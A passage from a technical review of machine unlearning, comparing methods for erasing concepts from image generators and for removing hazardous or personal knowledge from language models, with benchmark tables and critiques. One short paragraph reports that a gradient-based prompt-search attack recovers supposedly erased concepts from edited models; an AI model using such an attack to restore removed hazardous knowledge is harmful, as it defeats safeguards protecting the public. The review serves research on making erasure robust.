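A channel that is on for every prompt with the concept and off for every prompt without it scores $\log 2$, or 0.69. One that is on for half of the prompts in each group scores zero, and one that is on for 80% of prompts with the concept and 20% of those without it scores 0.19. ScaPre takes each channel's highest score over all the concepts and divides it by the highest score of any channel, which gives a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. Because ScaPre uses the maximum, a channel that matters to only one concept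 in fifty keeps its full score, whereas SalUn's average over the forget set would dilute it.

The two charges combine in one equation:

$$BW+WA=VC_E^{\top},$$

where $B$ has the weights $\alpha_i$ on its diagonal, $C_E$ holds the erased embeddings and $V$ their target outputs. In coordinates that follow the directions of $A$, each entry of the solution is the matching entry of $VC_E^{\top}$ divided by $\alpha_i+a_j$, where $a_j$ is the charge on direction $j$. Widely shared directions and revealing channels therefore get smaller weights. A last step moves the matrix part of the way back towards the original, by comparing how the outputs of different channels vary together.

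The printed equation can't be exactly what the program solves. Deng, Li and colleagues write that they often set the targets $V$ to zero, but then the only solution is $W=0$, which would delete the layer's response to every prompt. The last step, as printed, would leave $W$ at zero. The program presumably calculates a change to the original weights or uses other targets.

They tested ScaPre on the ten Imagenette classes and on fifty other objects. "Changing mask" is the method from *Sculpting Memory*.

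| Method | 10 objects, still recognised | CLIP score | 50 objects, still recognised | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.9% | 31.43 | 87.7% | 31.43 | 13.9 |
| ScaPre | 0.8% | 30.43 | 3.9% | 29.41 | 17.2 |
| UCE | 8.5% | 29.45 | 0.0% | 22.23 | 56.8 |
| Changing mask | 9.6% | 29.25 | 22.5% | 28.83 | 14.9 |
| ESD | 38.7% | 30.14 | 19.6% | 28.21 | 18.1 |
| MACE | 78.5% | 31.02 | 78.9% | 31.23 | 17.7 |

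ScaPre erased fifty objects in 120 seconds and was the only method in the table to remove nearly all of them without severely damaging the model. The ten-object and fifty-object tests use different objects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a longer list. ESD erased the fifty objects more completely than the ten.

Deng, Li and colleagues claim that ScaPre can forget up to five times as many concepts as the best rival at acceptable quality, but that figure depends on where they set the limit for acceptable quality. At fifty objects, the changing mask had a better FID than ScaPre and a slightly lower CLIP score, though it erased less. The comparison also leaves out SPEED and Forget-It-All, the latter of which reached about 45 objects by its own standard of acceptable quality.

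Interference is easier to see in another test, in which Deng, Li and colleagues erased ten classes and checked fifteen similar-looking ones, such as other dog breeds and other kinds of ball. After editing with ScaPre, the erased classes were recognisable in 5.8% of pictures. The similar classes were recognisable in 76.3%, down from 86.6% in the unedited model. UCE erased the ten classes slightly more thoroughly but left the similar ones recognisable in only 5.6% of pictures. ScaPre's losses were largest among the balls. With footballs and volleyballs erased, recognition of ping-pong balls fell from 94% to 61%.

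The other test measured accuracy on kept concepts as the erase list grew, with and without each part of the method.

| Version | 5 erased | 10 erased | 25 erased | 50 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ScaPre | 85.4% | 83.2% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| Without $S$ | 83.8% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 63.9% |
| Without $R$ | 82.9% | 81.2% | 71.5% | 62.6% |
| Without the step back towards the original | 83.2% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
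| Without channel weights | 82.6% | 79.8% | 60.4% | 55.2% |

Each part of the method made little difference with five concepts but a large difference with fifty, which fits the idea that overlap becomes more of a problem as the number of concepts grows. The channel weights helped most, adding 17 points at fifty concepts. Damping slowed the damage but did not stop it, since even the full method lost 13 points between five concepts and fifty.

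ScaPre, UCE and SPEED edit only the cross-attention keys and values, so they may hide a concept without removing it. One attack uses the edited model's gradients to find new prompts, and it recovered erased concepts in 61% of attempts against ScaPre and 93% against UCE.

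## Interference and weight selection in language models

A language model's forget set is text, and much of any text has little to do with the target concept. A research paper on viruses, for example, is largely ordinary English, which the model must still be able to use. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) divides individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts, into two groups. Some are specific to the forget set, so the model can stop predicting them and still do as well as possible on the retain set. Suppressing the others makes the model worse at what it should keep.

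The same fact can also answer many different questions. A model that no longer gives someone's birthplace when asked directly may still fill it in when completing a sentence. *CAP* (2026) reports that RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, has 13,131 test questions about 200 people, or about 66 per person. WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers often use MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, to see what else the model has lost.

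WMDP has three domains, so it would suit a test of erasing several at once, but the two WMDP studies with the most detailed results erase one domain per run.

### Conflict between forget and retain gradients

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* measures the conflict between the forget and retain gradients while removing cyberattack knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. It uses gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget text and lowers it on the retain text, here Wikipedia articles. The cosine between the two gradients averaged −0.40 over 100 training steps, a stronger conflict than the −0.12 in *AIM*. In *AIM*, the conflict was worse in the later layers of the part of the model that processes images.

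Gradient difference reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget text, so a cosine of −0.40 means the ordinary training gradients of the two texts have a cosine of +0.40. Learning to predict papers on hacking moves the weights in partly the same direction as learning to predict encyclopedia articles, probably because the model learns English from both. Much of this conflict might appear with any forget text, so it is weak evidence that cyberattack knowledge in particular is hard to separate from other knowledge.

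The gradients still conflicted after gradient surgery, with an average cosine of −0.52 in a run with PCGrad and −0.35 with SAGO, the sign-based method. But both methods protected the model much better than plain gradient difference did. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU.

| Method | Biology questions | MMLU, biology erased | Cyberattack questions | MMLU, cyberattacks erased |
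|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 59.8% | 44.4% | 59.8% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| With PCGrad | 24.5% | 53.0% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| With SAGO | 26.0% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 59.7% |

Erasing biology with gradient difference lowered the model's MMLU accuracy to chance, while erasing cyberattack knowledge lowered it by only four points. The published cosines come from the cyberattack runs. Measuring them for biology would show whether a stronger gradient conflict accounts for the greater damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* gives a reason to expect this, because in its analysis the least damage a given amount of forgetting can do depends on the dot product of the two gradients.

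The conflict can also vary during training. *CURE* (2026) tracks both losses in a film recommender built on Llama-2 7B and finds that an earlier unlearning method often switched direction in the first steps. Projecting updates onto a null space, as SPEED does for image generators, also limits the damage in language models. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the more aggressive methods brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing but substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while the null-space method preserved much more of the MMLU accuracy.

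### Conflict between forget targets

The cosines above compare forget gradients with retain gradients. *AIM* also compares the gradients of forget images with one another, but it does not separate pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people, so it cannot show whether different targets conflict.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It removes one WMDP domain at a time from three models and tests all three domains. When biology was the target, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 37.8% on biology, but by only 0.5 points on cyberattacks and 0.6 on chemistry. Across all models and targets, accuracy on the two untargeted domains fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

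Erasing one domain slightly weakened the others in all eighteen measurements. If the domains' gradients opposed each other, erasing one should have strengthened the others, so the domains look nearly independent and perhaps slightly aligned. In a joint run, that would cause dilution rather than cancellation. But the method is designed to be selective, so it may have prevented interactions that a plain joint run would show.

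The RWKU test in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* erases fifty people from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in one run. The overlap between the model's answers about them and the correct answers fell from 83.2 to 10.7 with gradient difference and to 3.9 with SAGO. On related people and facts that the model should have kept, the overlap fell from 85.1 to 15.5 with gradient difference and to 32.1 with SAGO. The best result on this related material was 56.9, using SAGO with a gentler forget loss called SimNPO. Interference between the fifty people did not prevent their erasure, but the collateral damage was large. There is no matching run for one person, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the number of targets.

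### Selecting neurons

Researchers were already looking for neurons that store private data in 2023, mainly in older models that fill in missing words. WAGLE, from 2024, scores individual weights in modern language models by their influence on forgetting, while taking account of the knowledge to keep. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, returned to neurons. They score the outputs of the second feed-forward layer in each block by scaling a neuron's activity from zero to its normal value $\beta_i$ on example $i$ in $m$ steps, and adding up the gradients of the forget loss $L_i$:

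$$\mathrm{Att}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_i \beta_i\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a}\Big|_{a=j\beta_i/m}.$$

A neuron counts as critical if its score exceeds $t$ times the highest score in its layer. Training then freezes the other feed-forward neurons.

The formula adds signed scores over the whole forget set, so positive and negative scores can cancel, as in SalUn's mask. But the share of neurons selected is not fixed. About 1% of neurons counted as critical in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 70% to 90% in the smaller OLMo-1B. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the larger model stores the forget set in fewer neurons. The selection rule could also produce this difference, since one neuron with an extreme score can exclude nearly all the others in its layer.

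They compared training with this mask to the same training on all neurons, using two benchmarks. TOFU consists of facts about invented authors. LUME combines invented stories, fake personal details and real documents in one forget set.

| Model and benchmark | Critical neurons | Forget questions still answered, all neurons | Critical only | Retain questions answered, all neurons | Critical only |
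|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, TOFU | 0.6% | 10.3% | 20.0% | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-1B, TOFU | 90% | 22.8% | 10.3% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, LUME | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| OLMo-1B, LUME | 70% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 85.4% |

On TOFU, the mask made LLaMA2-7B retain more and forget less, as usually happens when fewer weights can be edited. The clearest gain was on LUME, where the same model retained nine points more and still answered none of the questions about the material to be forgotten. One mask thus suppressed three kinds of text at once. But the suppression was crude. When asked about forgotten facts, the edited OLMo-1B repeatedly output the digits "16", which a model that had never seen those facts would probably not do.

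Agarwal and colleagues also varied $t$ from 0.1 to 1.0, but only for OLMo-1B on LUME. Retention and the overall score mostly improved as the number of editable neurons fell, with a dip at 0.5. As written, their rule selects no neurons when $t$ is 1.0, because no score can exceed the highest one. The trend therefore suggests that this model needs few, if any, feed-forward edits to forget.

The model can still forget because its attention layers remain fully trainable. In LLaMA2-7B these layers hold roughly a third of the weights, so the total edit budget is far larger than 1%. The sweep therefore supports freezing most feed-forward neurons, but not a tiny edit budget. It also used no random masks, so it can't show whether the scores pick the right neurons. A mask that included neurons that also matter to the retain set did slightly better than one that excluded them.

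### Facts stored in known weights

*LACUNA* makes it possible to check whether a method selects the weights that store the facts to be erased. It trains two language models on invented people in six groups, and lets each group's data change only its own random 5% of the weights in most layers. Three groups form the forget set, so the facts to erase are in a known 15% of those weights. It then measures whether unlearning changes that 15% more than the rest, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

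For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the best of three existing methods. An "oracle" that used gradient difference on the true 15% scored 0.915, but SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well. Habbati and colleagues' results with random masks also suggest that a network can stop producing something without an edit to the right weights.

The location mattered more for whether the erasure lasted. After further training on other people's details, the oracle's models leaked the fewest forgotten addresses, while SimNPO's leaked more. The two resisted leaking numerical details, such as phone numbers, equally well. The main comparison lacks gradient difference with a random mask of the same size, so some of the oracle's advantage may come from changing fewer weights. Ordinary training might not store facts in such separate places.

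Here too, some methods erased poorly in early trials when the forget and retain sets held the same kind of detail, such as one group's email addresses and another's. All the main tests therefore pair different kinds of detail, which makes them easier than many real erasure requests.

### Reserving weights during training

Finding a concept's weights after training is difficult, so a developer can instead decide in advance which weights will store it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach, using masks during training to control which data change which weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology in each layer block of a model with 254 million weights.

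The training data were Wikipedia articles in three groups:

- Articles labelled as biology pass through the whole network, but their gradients change only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, which teaches it to work without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole network as usual, including any that contain unlabelled biology.

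After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removes what the model learned about biology. Unlabelled text on the target also mostly changes the reserved weights once they have begun to specialise, so the third group does little to prevent removal. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled. After removal, the model performed only as well on Spanish as if it had been trained normally on less than 1% of that unlabelled text.

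The erasure was hard to undo. Retraining on biology took 350 steps to restore the original performance, compared with 50 after RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal features. A model trained without biology and related subjects also took 350 steps. After the erasure, the model was about as good at general subjects as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it was about as good as one trained with 38% less. With the strictest masking, the model was also poor at biology before removal, so it could not serve users who were allowed that knowledge.

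Shilov and colleagues reserved weights for only one target per model. Their method still changes the edit-budget problem, because removal no longer requires finding suitable weights or combining gradients. Instead, the developer must choose the targets before training and reserve enough weights for each.

### Four domains in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested several domains in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each domain to every feed-forward layer, and switching off a module removes its domain. Text from a domain always trains its own module but only sometimes trains the shared network.

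The first experiments used children's stories, with four of 48 topics treated as removable. Each result is a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. Each test removed three or four topics together.

| Method | Other topics | Kept removable topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
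| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio for stories the model never saw is high, at 0.78, because all the stories use similar language. GRAM matched the filtered models closely, while light retraining almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt. Increasing the number of removable topics from four to twenty hardly affected the topics to keep, but it made removal slightly weaker, with ratios between about 0.65 and 0.74. Roland and colleagues attribute the weaker removal to having less text per topic.

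The more realistic test used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in a model with 800 million weights. GRAM again came close to filtering, which needed five separate models and five times the computation. GRAM's modules can also be combined. Virology performance stayed the same whether the other three modules were on or off, although training never switched on all four for fully labelled text. Low-rank adapters trained separately for each domain generally did worse when added together, much as separately trained modules can interfere in image generators. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM avoids this interference.

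The four modules add about 197 million weights, a quarter of the number in the original model. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to five billion weights, but the researchers did not test how later instruction training would affect the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

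### Millions of overlapping masks

Giving every target its own module is impractical when there are millions of targets. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) reduces the number of modules by grouping the training data by meaning before dividing the weights into separate blocks. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let targets share neurons. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000, and each article uses its own random set of 100 from the pool.

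Two articles share just over one pool neuron on average, and each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Facts found in only one article collect in that article's 100 neurons, where fewer other articles interfere with them. Widely repeated facts collect in the shared 500. Switching an article to its nearest neighbour's mask removed facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles repeat, much as retraining without the article did. Two gradient-based methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

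The number of neurons per article affected how much the model remembered, but not how well it could forget. Greater overlap between masks weakened memory and let slightly more knowledge leak into the shared neurons. Targets can therefore share weights, as long as each has a sufficiently distinct combination.

This works by choosing a mask each time the model runs, so the erased knowledge is still in the weights. Ghosal and colleagues mention permanent deletion, which sets an article's neurons to zero, but they only switch masks in their experiments. Each mask covers 1.25% of the pool. Allowing for overlap between masks, deleting six articles would remove 7% of the pool, deleting 55 would remove 50%, and deleting 100 would remove 72%. Every other article would lose about the same share of its neurons. A company that runs the model itself can stop using a mask, but one that releases the weights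 would have to delete the neurons, and a long list of deletion requests would then damage everything else in the pool.
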